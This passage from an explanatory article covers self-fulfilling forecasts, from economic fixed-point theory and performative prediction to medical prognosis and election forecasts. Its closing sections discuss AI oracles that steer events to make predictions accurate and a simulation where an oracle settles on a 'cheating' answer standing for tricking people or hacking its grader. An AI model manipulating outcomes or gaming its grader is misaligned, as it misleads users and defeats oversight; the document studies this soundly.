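A correct public forecast may exist without any forecaster ever finding it. As Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If half the favourite's supporters distrust the polls, for example, the correct forecast is no longer 0.78. Grunberg and Modigliani were therefore too optimistic in concluding that the main difficulties of social prediction were those of private prediction. Palacio-Vera also describes a 1964 extension by Rothschild, in which farmers decide what to grow based on expected prices. Prices swung by less each time until they settled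 if the public forecast was exactly right, but never reached equilibrium if it was slightly off.

The assumption of continuity has drawn more criticism. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics hold that real social reactions are so rarely continuous that the 1954 result hardly ever applies. The objection that votes come in whole numbers matters little for forecasts of probabilities, since a person's chance of voting can change smoothly even though the person either votes or doesn't. Thresholds are a more serious problem. If a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below 60%, forecasts of 59% and 61% can lead to very different results.

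Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. By then, though, the 1954 proofs had helped to shape economics. In 1961 John Muth built on them in his theory of rational expectations, which generalises the perfect foresight that Morgenstern had criticised. Modigliani and Simon both disapproved of Muth's theory.

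### How many forecasts would be correct

The existence proof leaves open whether there is one correct forecast or a thousand, and without continuity there may be none. Four small functions cover the main possibilities:

| Reaction function | Forecasts that hold once published |
|---|---|
| f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p | 0.4 only |
| f(p) = p | Every forecast |
| f(p) = 1 if p is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise | None |
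| The bank: f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9) | 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 |

The first two functions belong to one family, which *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* uses to model events whose chance moves towards the forecast. The event's chance after publication is a weighted average of the forecast and the chance it would have had anyway. In the first row, each has a weight of one half and the chance without a forecast is 0.4. If the forecast's weight rose to 0.99, readers would be far more suggestible, but 0.4 would still be the only correct forecast. At a weight of exactly 1, every forecast would be correct, whatever the chance would have been without it. So a strong influence on readers doesn't by itself make more than one forecast correct. The bank has three correct forecasts because its depositors react more sharply to some changes in the forecast than to others.

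A hospital could come close to the third function, even though it looks artificial. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, uses the example of a system that predicts which discharged patients will soon return. Suppose the hospital sends a nurse to everyone with a predicted risk of 0.5 or more, that the visits always work, and that a certain patient will return without one. If the forecast is 0.9, the hospital sends the nurse and the patient stays well, whereas if it is 0.1, nobody visits and the patient returns. No forecast is correct, and Harel likewise concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases. This matters little to the hospital, which would much prefer the false forecast of 0.9 because it leads to the visit that keeps the patient at home.

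Correct forecasts can exist even when people's reactions jump at some threshold. Suppose depositors stay calm if the forecast chance of a bank run is below 0.5 and panic otherwise. The actual chance of a run is 0.1 if they stay calm and 0.9 if they panic, so forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both correct. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) uses the general result behind this example, the Knaster–Tarski theorem. For a single probability, the theorem guarantees a fixed point if a higher forecast never lowers the event's chance, whether or not f is continuous.

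The direction of the reaction also affects how many forecasts can be correct. Palacio-Vera calls people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do "hermits", and people who do the same "trackers". Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If hermits make f fall as p rises, f can cross the rising diagonal only once, so there is at most one correct forecast. Trackers make f rise, and a rising curve can meet the diagonal many times.

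In Palacio-Vera's model, people also revise their expectations after each mistake. If there are enough hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker who fully believes the forecast, a correct public prediction is possible even when a correct private one is not. The forecaster's main obstacle is then getting people to believe the forecast, rather than knowing enough to make it.

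Heitzig's concern is that several different public forecasts could each prove accurate, rather than that none would. In an example much like the bank, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. A forecast of 0.1 or 0.9 would be accurate once the investors had read it. So would 0.8, but it would be unstable. Heitzig proposes that the oracle avoid choosing among them by reporting a set of probabilities.

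### Stable and unstable forecasts

Suppose the newspaper prints a forecast, learns what chance of a run resulted, and prints that number as the next day's forecast, and does this every day. If it starts at 0.3, it then prints 0.246, 0.195 and 0.155, and its forecasts approach 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, it then prints 0.718 and 0.738, and its forecasts climb towards 0.9. A forecast of 0.6 is correct, but it is an unstable fixed point, because starting slightly lower leads to 0.1 and starting slightly higher leads to 0.9. The fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9 are stable.

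The slope of f at a fixed point usually determines whether the point is stable. If a forecast misses the fixed point by a small amount, the next one misses it by roughly that amount times the slope. At 0.1 the bank's curve has a slope of 0.4, so each day's miss is less than half the last. At 0.6 the slope is about 1.2, so the misses grow. A fixed point is therefore stable if the slope is between −1 and 1, and unstable if it is outside that range.

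A negative slope makes the forecasts overshoot. In the election example, the slope at 0.78 is about −0.9. A pollster who starts at 0.9 and keeps correcting would publish 0.64, 0.87, 0.68 and 0.85, approaching 0.78 very slowly. With f(p) = 1 − p, where the slope is exactly −1, the same starting forecast would lead the pollster to alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 forever, although a forecast of 0.5 would have been right.

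When the outcome always changes by less than some fixed fraction, below 1, of the change in the forecast, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point. Repeated correction converges to it from any starting point. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as a world that "dampens" the influence of a prediction.

A forecast can be stable whether or not its outcome is good for people. The bank's two stable forecasts are a calm week and a probable collapse. Fybish and Susnjak give a grimmer example, a system that predicts which patients will die. If doctors respond to a high predicted risk by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient dies and the prediction comes true. Correcting the forecast against outcomes won't reveal this mistake, because the outcomes match the forecast.

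Fybish and Susnjak also report a disagreement over whether to welcome such influence where it improves outcomes or to model people's responses and cancel the effect. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi finds both approaches unsatisfactory, because the first may let the modellers' values undermine the credibility of their forecasts and the second may throw away real benefits. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (2025) argues that researchers who study bias and fairness in algorithms have so far paid too little attention to these questions.

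### Models that retrain on their own effects

Machine learning researchers took up the problem late, because the field's standard theory assumes that a model's predictions don't change the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption. In its framework, the distribution of data depends on which model is in use. For example, if a bank's model predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

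Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own release produces. This is the same fixed point as before, but for a whole model instead of a single number. Retraining replaces the newspaper's daily correction. The developer releases a model, collects the resulting data, fits a new model to them and releases that one.

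"Performative Prediction" gives the example of a biased coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast. With illustrative numbers, the chance of heads for one type of coin is 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast chance. A model trained before anyone used its forecasts might predict 0.7. After its release the chance is 0.74, so the retrained model predicts 0.74, the next predicts 0.748, and the forecasts settle at 0.75. That forecast is stable, but a forecast of about 0.83 has a lower expected squared error once the forecast's effect on the coin is included.

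Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how strongly a change in the data alters the direction in which training pushes the model, and γ how sharply the loss rises around the best model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its initial value or less. The proof uses Banach's theorem, as in the case of one probability. If any of the three conditions behind the formula fails, retraining may never converge.

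Large neural networks don't satisfy the condition on γ, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a related result for generative models that train partly on their own output. Retraining these models converges if that output makes up a small enough share of the new training data.

The framework also assumes that people have no memory, so releasing the same model twice has the same effect both times. This assumption is reasonable for a navigation app with millions of daily users, but much less so for the bank, which can fail only once. People may also stop trusting a forecaster who is repeatedly wrong, which would change the reaction function. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work that allows for this loss of trust.

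*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why researchers have studied stable models so much. A developer can check whether a model is stable by collecting data after its release and seeing whether retraining changes it. To check that a model has the lowest possible loss, the developer would have to know what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data collected after its release gives the developer no reason to doubt it.

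Until recently, nearly all proofs that developers could find stable predictions assumed some form of continuity. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removed this assumption for cases in which forecasts affect only the outcome, and not the information on which the forecaster bases them. People's reactions may jump as much as they like. One suitable algorithm works as follows:

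1. For each forecast it could make next, the algorithm adds up its past errors, giving most weight to occasions when it made a similar forecast. A positive total means that such forecasts have been too low.
2. It picks a forecast for which the total is zero. If every total is positive it forecasts 1, and if every total is negative it forecasts 0.
3. It observes the outcome, adds the new error to its record and repeats.
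4. After many rounds, the finished forecaster answers each new question by picking one of its past forecasting rules at random.

The second step uses the intermediate value theorem again. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had to assume that readers' reactions vary continuously with the forecast. Here, the algorithm's designer chose smooth weights, which make the totals vary continuously with the forecast however readers react. After n rounds, the average error is roughly proportional to 1/√n, about as good as in ordinary prediction problems where nobody reacts to the forecast.

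The random choice in the last step lets the method work even when no single forecast is correct. In Perdomo's example, the event's chance is always 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. A forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a number barely above it is right on average, because the two errors cancel. The method also gives forecasts that are accurate on average in the hospital example, but only if 0.4999 and 0.5 are treated as practically the same number. Patients with a forecast of 0.4999 always return and those with a forecast of 0.5 never do, so each forecast is badly wrong when checked separately.

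Accuracy in this sense can also be useless. In the example with the 0.01 gaps, the random forecaster says almost exactly 0.5 every time and has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible there. A forecaster who always said 0 would make the event happen only 1% of the time and have an expected squared error of 0.01. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) had already shown that stable models can be far from the best available. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should steer the outcome as well as match it. How useful that advice is to a bank or a hospital depends on how good the outcome that is easiest to predict would be.

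## Measured effects of published forecasts

The reaction functions discussed so far are all invented. Researchers have come closest to measuring real ones in medicine, where doctors make the same kind of forecast for thousands of patients.

### Harmful models that look accurate

Doctors use prediction models to decide who gets a treatment. If a treatment is scarce or hard on the body, they may reserve it for patients with good prospects. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues worked out when this practice harms patients without making the model look less accurate.

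Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people, because the side effects are unpleasant. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and keeps radiotherapy for the patients with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has taken it away from the people it helped most. With illustrative numbers:

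| | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Hospital follows the model | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In the table, following the model causes 20 more deaths and raises its AUC.

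Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. Such a model's forecasts need not be fixed points. In their example, the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% survived. A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, would reveal that gap but not whether the model had done harm, because a model that saved lives would also have made its old predictions wrong. The paper proves that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated in use only if doctors' decisions don't change, or change only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect, so a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed patients' outcomes.

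A rising AUC can also reflect better care. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, and the model led it to treat patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival would improve and the gap between the groups would widen. Interpreting the AUC therefore requires knowing how doctors treated patients before the model was introduced.

These results come from proofs and simulations, with no patient data. The proofs assume that the model adds a single yes-or-no fact about each patient and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In the simulations, harmful models could raise AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually large treatment effects. This shows that a hospital could miss the harm, but not how many have. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to a real score for small cell lung cancer meant to spare patients with poor prospects from overtreatment. They also note that American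 and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus on predictive performance.

### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

Some people whose hearts stop are resuscitated but remain in a coma. Doctors test them for brain damage. If the prognosis is poor, doctors and family may withdraw life support, and the patient then dies even if the test was wrong.

Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, call the prognosis a "transformative" prophecy if the patient would otherwise have recovered, and an "operative" one if the patient would have done badly anyway. The hospital's records look the same in both cases. But if a test is wrongly optimistic, treatment continues and doctors see the mistake. Doctors therefore get feedback on only one kind of error, and Mertens and colleagues fear that this makes them more pessimistic.

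Researchers who develop a new test can hide its results from the treating doctors, although only 9 of 73 studies in one review reported doing so. Even when the results are hidden, the doctors still see older tests, and if one of these wrongly leads them to withdraw treatment, a new test that makes the same error will appear to have predicted correctly. An algorithm trained on the hospital's records will also learn the error.

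How many of these patients might have recovered? Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, put the question to 38 specialists from several countries. The cases came from one American centre, which treated 2,391 eligible comatose patients between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four specialists looked at each of these 1,431 deaths and separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued:

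| Specialists' estimates | Share of the 1,431 deaths |
|---|---|
| All below 1% | 36.2% |
| Some below 1%, some at least 1% | 47.9% |
| All at least 1% | 15.9% |

The paper's headline figure, 63.8%, is the share of these patients whom at least one specialist gave some chance of recovery. This count is generous because it includes a patient even if only one specialist put the chance as high as 1%. The specialists all put the chance below 10% in 85.8% of cases, and all put it at 10% or higher in only 18 cases. They also knew that the patients had died, they had trained in a field that lacks feedback on such predictions, and nobody can check their estimates. Elmer and colleagues calculate that counting all the uncertain cases as potential recoveries would raise the share of good outcomes from 26% to 86%, a range too wide to be useful to a doctor.

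Patients who stay on treatment provide better evidence. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 people in eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Relying on a single test in the first week would have led doctors to wrongly predict a poor outcome for some of them. Of the patients who did well, 5 of 29 had lacked pupil and corneal reflexes, and 2 of 19 had shown a highly abnormal brain-wave pattern. Sixteen patients had bad results on at least two different tests by day 14, and none of them did well.

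This is reassuring about combined tests, and Goetze and colleagues cite larger groups of patients in South Korea and Italy with the same result. But only about 30 patients had good outcomes, so the true error rate could be nearly 10% even though the tests made no errors. The combined tests also identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly, so most prognoses have to rely on less certain evidence.

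The study left out 39 patients because their doctors had withdrawn treatment early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did badly on continued care, which makes it less likely that many of them would have recovered. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports no unexpected late recovery in another group, who stayed on treatment despite poor findings.

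The danger of a self-fulfilling forecast is probably greatest when the tests disagree or doctors act early. In the hospital records studied in *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of patients with an indeterminate prognosis. A mildly pessimistic forecast could have decided the outcome for those patients.

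### When a forecast of low risk is the dangerous one

A model can also endanger patients by underestimating their risk. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, by Zezulka and Genin, discusses a case based on a 1997 study from Pittsburgh, in which a model predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The model rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others, although asthma also affects the lungs. It did so because doctors had always sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they did well.

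The forecast accurately described past patients. If doctors had used it to decide whom to admit, they would have sent asthmatics home, and many more of them would have died. The forecast of low risk would have been self-defeating. Zezulka and Genin consider this kind of failure easier to discover than the self-fulfilling kind, because somebody will notice that supposedly safe patients are dying. The pneumonia case was a near miss, so it provides no count of actual deaths, but it shows that a model can be dangerous even when the data are good and the doctors have treated everyone well.

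### Election forecasts and turnout

In October 2016, well-known forecasts gave Hillary Clinton an 84% to 90% chance of becoming president. After losing, Clinton described people who hadn't voted because they thought she didn't need them, and who later apologised (quoted in *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"*).

A race can look more settled when a forecast gives a candidate's chance of winning instead of their expected share of the vote. For example, a candidate expected to get 52% of the vote has roughly an 84% chance of winning if forecasts of this kind typically miss by about two points.

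Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) tested the effects of election forecasts experimentally in *Projecting Confidence*. In a survey experiment, people who saw probabilities became more certain who would win, and many were confused about what the numbers meant. The second experiment was a voting game, in which forecasts reduced turnout. Its 1,171 participants came from an online panel that was not a random sample of the public, according to Pew Research Center.

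Because the researchers controlled the forecasts, they could attribute the drop in turnout to the forecasts. But they measured turnout in a game, and people vote in real elections partly out of habit or duty. A drop in turnout changes the result only if one side loses more votes than the other. Westwood and colleagues found that probabilistic forecasts were especially prominent in outlets with liberal audiences, so the forecasts could have affected Clinton's supporters more. They accept that their work cannot definitively establish whether forecasts decided the 2016 election.

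According to *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, the forecaster Nate Silver objected that participants who saw probabilities were underconfident. If so, they didn't mistake a likely win for a certain one. This is a fair reply to the charge that probabilities mislead people, but it doesn't remove the effect on turnout, because a voter can stay at home after correctly concluding that the race is lopsided.

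Later experiments have mostly measured what voters expect. Before the 2022 French presidential election, forecasts of vote shares made people's expectations more accurate. Forecasts of each candidate's probability of winning helped people predict who would reach the second round, but sometimes made their expectations about vote shares less accurate than if they had seen no forecast. These results do not establish how many people a forecast keeps from voting. Pew Research Center notes that turnout tends to be higher when people are unsure who will win, though not all studies find this.

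Researchers also cannot determine from forecasters' records whether published forecasts influence elections. In a paper discussed in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood argue that presidential elections are too rare to test the forecasts' accuracy. Separating a forecast's accuracy from its influence would take even more elections.

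### Hit songs and prediction markets

The sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts measured influence more directly in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). In their online music market, 12,207 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Once the songs had real download counts, the researchers inverted the popularity ranking, so the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered, so the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order. Participants also downloaded fewer songs overall, and a song's popularity depended less on its appeal.

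The researchers made the ranking false on purpose, so any effect it had on later downloads came from influence, not foresight. This influence was limited because listeners could hear for themselves that a song was good, an independent check that depositors deciding whether to join a bank run don't have.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, are closer to published forecasts. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that these prices also help people coordinate. A donor who privately doubts a candidate can learn from a public price that others do too. After Joe Biden debated Donald Trump in June 2024, the price on Polymarket for Biden's withdrawal from the race rose from about 19% to about 50% within a day or so, and Biden withdrew in July. But donors and party officials had also watched the debate, and they might have abandoned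 Biden even without a market.

Nechepurenko proposes an index to predict which price movements will affect behaviour. The index multiplies how well a movement persists, how far traders agree on its direction, and how widely the trading is spread among them. The market's price for a Trump victory rose by about 11 points after the debate, but only 2 points of that rise remained four hours later. The price rose by about the same amount after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, and stayed at the higher level. The index is roughly 0.15 for the first movement and 0.68 for the second.

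Those values are rough estimates, partly because data on how trading was spread were missing and the paper assumes the same figure for every event. More importantly, the index describes prices, and nobody has checked it against what donors, journalists or voters then did. The slope of the reaction function is therefore unknown, and Nechepurenko acknowledges that the size of the effect "remains an open empirical question".

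The paper gives a reason to think that more influential forecasts can be less accurate. In the 2024 election cycle, by one measure, 93% of markets on the small platform PredictIt predicted outcomes better than chance, compared with 67% on Polymarket, which was much larger and more widely cited. If donors react to prices, many will have been watching the less accurate platform.

### How to separate foresight from influence

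Suppose a score gives each of 200 patients a 0.9 risk of death, and a hospital shows it to the doctors of 100 of them, chosen at random. If 90 of those 100 die, the score looks perfectly calibrated. But if only 60 of the other 100 die, the score was much too high for patients whose doctors didn't see it, and showing it led to about 30 deaths. If 90 of the other 100 also die, the score would have been accurate even if no doctor had seen it. The hospital can't distinguish these two cases using only patients whose doctors saw the score, however many it adds, so a forecast's accuracy after publication doesn't show whether publishing it changed the outcome.

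Randomly withholding forecasts can show what effect they have, and a counterfactual oracle's erasure events use the same idea. For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives a random group of doctors or other carers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the remaining carers' patients. Randomising by carer is sensible because a doctor who has seen scores for half the patients on a ward may start to treat the other half differently. Comparing results before and after a hospital introduces a model gives weaker evidence, since other things may have changed at the same time.

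Such a trial measures how using the score affects patients. It doesn't always establish whether a poor prognosis was correct, because doctors without the score may withdraw treatment for other reasons. To test the prognosis, doctors would have to continue treatment even when a poor prognosis was credible, which might leave patients alive in a condition they would never have accepted. Mertens and colleagues therefore suggest working with researchers in countries where doctors rarely withdraw treatment.

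Another approach is to change what the model predicts. Statisticians call the results that a person would have under each possible decision "potential outcomes". Let Y₁ be 1 if a patient would survive with treatment, and Y₀ be 1 if the same patient would survive without it. If doctors treat a share t of the patients of some type, chosen without regard to their individual prospects, the survival rate for that type is

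t × P(Y₁ = 1) + (1 − t) × P(Y₀ = 1).

An ordinary model learns this mixture from past records, and its forecast goes out of date as soon as doctors use it to change t. The two probabilities in the formula don't depend on t, so they stay correct when doctors act on them, provided the forecast affects patients only through the choice of treatment.

For the cancer patients, such a model might predict 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it for fast-growing tumours, and 60% with it and 55% without it for slow-growing ones. A hospital that had to ration radiotherapy could see who would gain most from it. For an asthmatic with pneumonia, the model would predict a low risk in intensive care and a high risk at home.

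Zezulka and Genin prefer this to two other responses. One is to allow for readers' reactions and publish a fixed point, but that forecast may accurately predict a disaster that could have been avoided. The other is to publish whatever number has the best consequences, but this hides a value judgement in the forecast, so people who disagree about values can no longer use it to settle anything.

Zezulka and Genin give the example of a dispute over job training. One side wants to give places on the best courses to unemployed people at moderate risk of staying out of work, because it considers training those at highest risk a waste. The other wants to help those at highest risk first. In Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that people at high risk had been less likely to get the most effective courses, although they stood to benefit most. An ordinary forecast shows only that such people tend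 to stay unemployed, which seems to support the first side, but a forecast of what would happen with and without each course shows that helping them first is also efficient.

These forecasts are harder to make because nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. Researchers need large randomised trials, or records of everything that influenced both the decision and the result. If a hospital has sent every asthmatic to intensive care, researchers can't learn from its records how asthmatics fare when sent home.

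The effects of public forecasts are even harder to measure. When a newspaper forecasts a bank run, the announcement is the treatment, and the potential outcomes are the values of f(p), one for each number the newspaper could print. The newspaper prints one number about one bank and then learns only whether the bank failed, whereas a hospital can compare thousands of patients with and without the forecast.

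## Whether a pure predictor steers the events it predicts

Muehlhauser classed predictors among the oracles without goals, and then argued that a powerful one acquires a goal anyway. The argument draws on Dewey's draft, and it is surprising because a predictor has no instruction to change anything. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A predictor with enough data and computing power arrives at an accurate model of the world.
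2. The predictor is part of the world, so an accurate model includes the predictor, the people who question it and what they do with its answers.
3. The probability it gives to an event therefore depends on what would happen if it gave that probability.
4. So the predictor "selects" predictions that make themselves accurate.
5. It therefore has an implicit goal, that the world should match its predictions, and this goal may conflict with what people want.

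If this is right, builders can't make an oracle safe by leaving goals out of it, because accuracy alone would supply one. The bank-run example shows what is at stake. The chance of a run is 0.3 if the newspaper prints nothing, and three forecasters might handle the depositors' reactions differently:

- A forecaster that ignores its readers prints 0.3. It is wrong, because the forecast lowers the chance to about 0.25.
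- A forecaster that looks for a number that will still be right after publication prints 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on how it looks.
- A forecaster that compares the expected scores of all possible announcements prints 1. Announcing a certain run makes a run about 95% likely, and no other announcement has a lower expected squared error.

Only the forecaster that compares scores chooses its announcement for its effect on the bank. Muehlhauser's first three steps lead at most to a forecaster that looks for a number that will still be accurate once announced, but the fourth step requires one that compares scores.

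### From a consistent answer to a preferred one

Muehlhauser had in mind predictors that use Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and favours the shorter ones. No computer can carry it out in full, and one reader of the post complained that one can learn little from such mathematics about machines anyone could build. The first two steps no longer depend on Solomonoff induction, because language models learn from text that discusses AI forecasters and their users, and so already have some model of a world with such systems in it.

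A system can model a forecaster without connecting that forecaster to the number the system itself is about to print. Another reader pointed out that a predictor might simulate a machine that happens to be itself, without anything in the program identifying it as such. The simulated forecasts would affect the simulated depositors, but the real forecast would not enter the calculation. Step 3 fails for such a system, which is why Byrnes hoped to build an oracle with no concept of "me".

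The bigger gap lies between steps 3 and 4. Step 3 establishes only that a correct forecast must satisfy f(p) = p, and three forecasts satisfy it for the bank. One of Muehlhauser's readers raised two harder cases, a world in which every forecast would be correct and a world in which none would. In all three cases, something other than the equation has to determine what the machine prints. If the builder adds a rule that picks the announcement with the best expected accuracy, the machine will behave as Muehlhauser feared. But the builder could also have it print "LOOPY" whenever the right answer depends too heavily on which answer it gives, as another reader suggested. The implicit goal comes from the accuracy rule, and a predictor can use a different rule to settle such cases.

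Muehlhauser acknowledged that a predictor in theory only applies Bayes' law, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, and doesn't search over its possible outputs. Such a calculation doesn't compare a week in which the newspaper printed 0.1 with a week in which it printed 0.9, and no part of the program works to change the data. One reader added that the calculation treats correct and incorrect predictions alike.

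This objection is good if the predictor is a formula, but weaker if it is a program with limited time. Practical programs often search by generating candidate answers and keeping those that fit best.

### Predict-O-Matic, and prophecy without self-awareness

"The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), a short story by the AI researcher Abram Demski, started a debate about whether a pure predictor could steer events. According to the post *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, the story is about a forecasting system that people set up to maximise accuracy, and that interferes with the world in ways they never intended. The system's answers move share prices and votes, and it nudges the world towards being easier to predict.

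That second effect can arise without any plan. In a discussion of the story, one participant imagined a man who often asks the system what he will do, and who tends to do what it predicts if he can see how. The first predictions make his behaviour slightly more regular. The system learns this pattern, especially the predictions that worked well as suggestions, and his behaviour becomes more regular still. The system gradually comes to make self-fulfilling predictions, though nobody designed it to find them.

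One reader fairly objected to a late episode of the story, in which the machine deliberately influences people's personalities even though this makes its predictions somewhat less accurate in the short term. Training a system only to make each prediction as accurate as possible doesn't reward it for giving a worse answer today to make tomorrow's questions easier. Its training would have to reward results over a longer period to produce that behaviour.

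In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) considered a version of the system that models most of the world roughly and looks more closely where details would improve the forecast. Some readers suggested that the system would be safer if it were unaware of itself. In a follow-up, Maxwell argued that this wouldn't be enough, because the problem could still arise if the system merely believed that some forecaster is nearly always right.

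His clearest case uses beam search, a method in which a program extends many possible answers side by side and keeps dropping the least plausible. Suppose the answers are stories about how the future will go, and in each of them a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail or that it will survive. With illustrative numbers:

1. The program starts with 500 stories in which the forecaster announces failure and 500 in which it announces survival.
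2. An announcement of failure always causes a panic, so the bank fails in all 500 of the first group. After an announcement of survival, the bank still fails in half of the stories.
3. The program has learned that this forecaster is never wrong, so it drops as implausible the 250 stories in which the bank fails after a reassuring announcement.
4. Announcements of failure now make up two thirds of the remaining stories, although they made up half at the start.

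The program has come to favour the announcement that more reliably fulfils itself. If the trusted forecaster is the program itself, but the program has information only about the forecaster's reputation, it may print the announcement it predicts and ruin the bank. It would do so without identifying itself as the forecaster or comparing a good outcome with a bad one.

Maxwell was not sure this would happen, because a change that makes one part of a story more plausible can make another part less so. The third step is also mistaken, because a record of accurate forecasts doesn't guarantee that the next one will be right, especially if the earlier forecasts had less influence on events. A better predictor would trust the forecaster less when its forecasts become more influential, instead of expecting whatever announcement keeps the record intact.

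Maxwell also answered the objection that a machine can't model itself in full, because the model would need a model of itself, and so on without end. Suppose the machine simulates a smaller version of itself, which simulates a still smaller one, until the innermost version crashes. The version just above it predicts a world with no forecast. The next one up predicts a world in which people have read that prediction, and so on outwards. For the bank, the successive predictions would be 0.3, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.16, moving towards 0.1. The newspaper reaches the same numbers by correcting its forecast every day, but the machine works through them before it prints anything. A machine that can model itself only in part can therefore still move towards a fixed point.

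The machine ends near the calm week only because it started from 0.3. Starting from 0.7, the same procedure would lead to a probable collapse. Maxwell's cases are good evidence that a predictor can make self-fulfilling forecasts without knowing that it exists, but weaker evidence for an implicit goal, because nothing in the nested simulation makes the machine select the forecast with the best score.

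### Four simulated oracles

In 2019 Armstrong ran a simulation that separates these possibilities. An oracle repeatedly announces a number x between −5 and 5, then observes a number y. Its loss is the squared error, (x − y)². The announcement determines the average of y, f(x), and y varies randomly around that average. The average follows 2x + 2 for announcements up to −1, x + 1 from −1 to 1, and a downward-curving parabola above 1.

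This curve has two fixed points. At −2, y typically varies by 1 in either direction, so the expected loss is 1. At 4, it varies by 4, so the expected loss is 16. Only the point at 4 is stable. Below −2.5 the randomness disappears, and announcing −2.5 has an expected loss of only 0.25, although it isn't quite a fixed point. Armstrong also added a tiny region around 2.5 where the loss is zero, to represent cheating, such as an answer that tricks people or hacks the system that grades the oracle.

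Four oracles faced this problem for 10,000 turns each:

| Oracle | How it chose its answer | Where it settled | Expected loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its influence | Announced the average of all the outcomes so far | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 at 4, and 9 at −5 |
| 11 possible answers | Tried every whole number, then kept the one with the lowest average loss | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 in both cases |
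| 101 possible answers | Did the same with steps of 0.1 | 2.5, the cheating answer | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Averaged only the outcomes that followed a hidden answer | 1 | 0, leaving out random variation |

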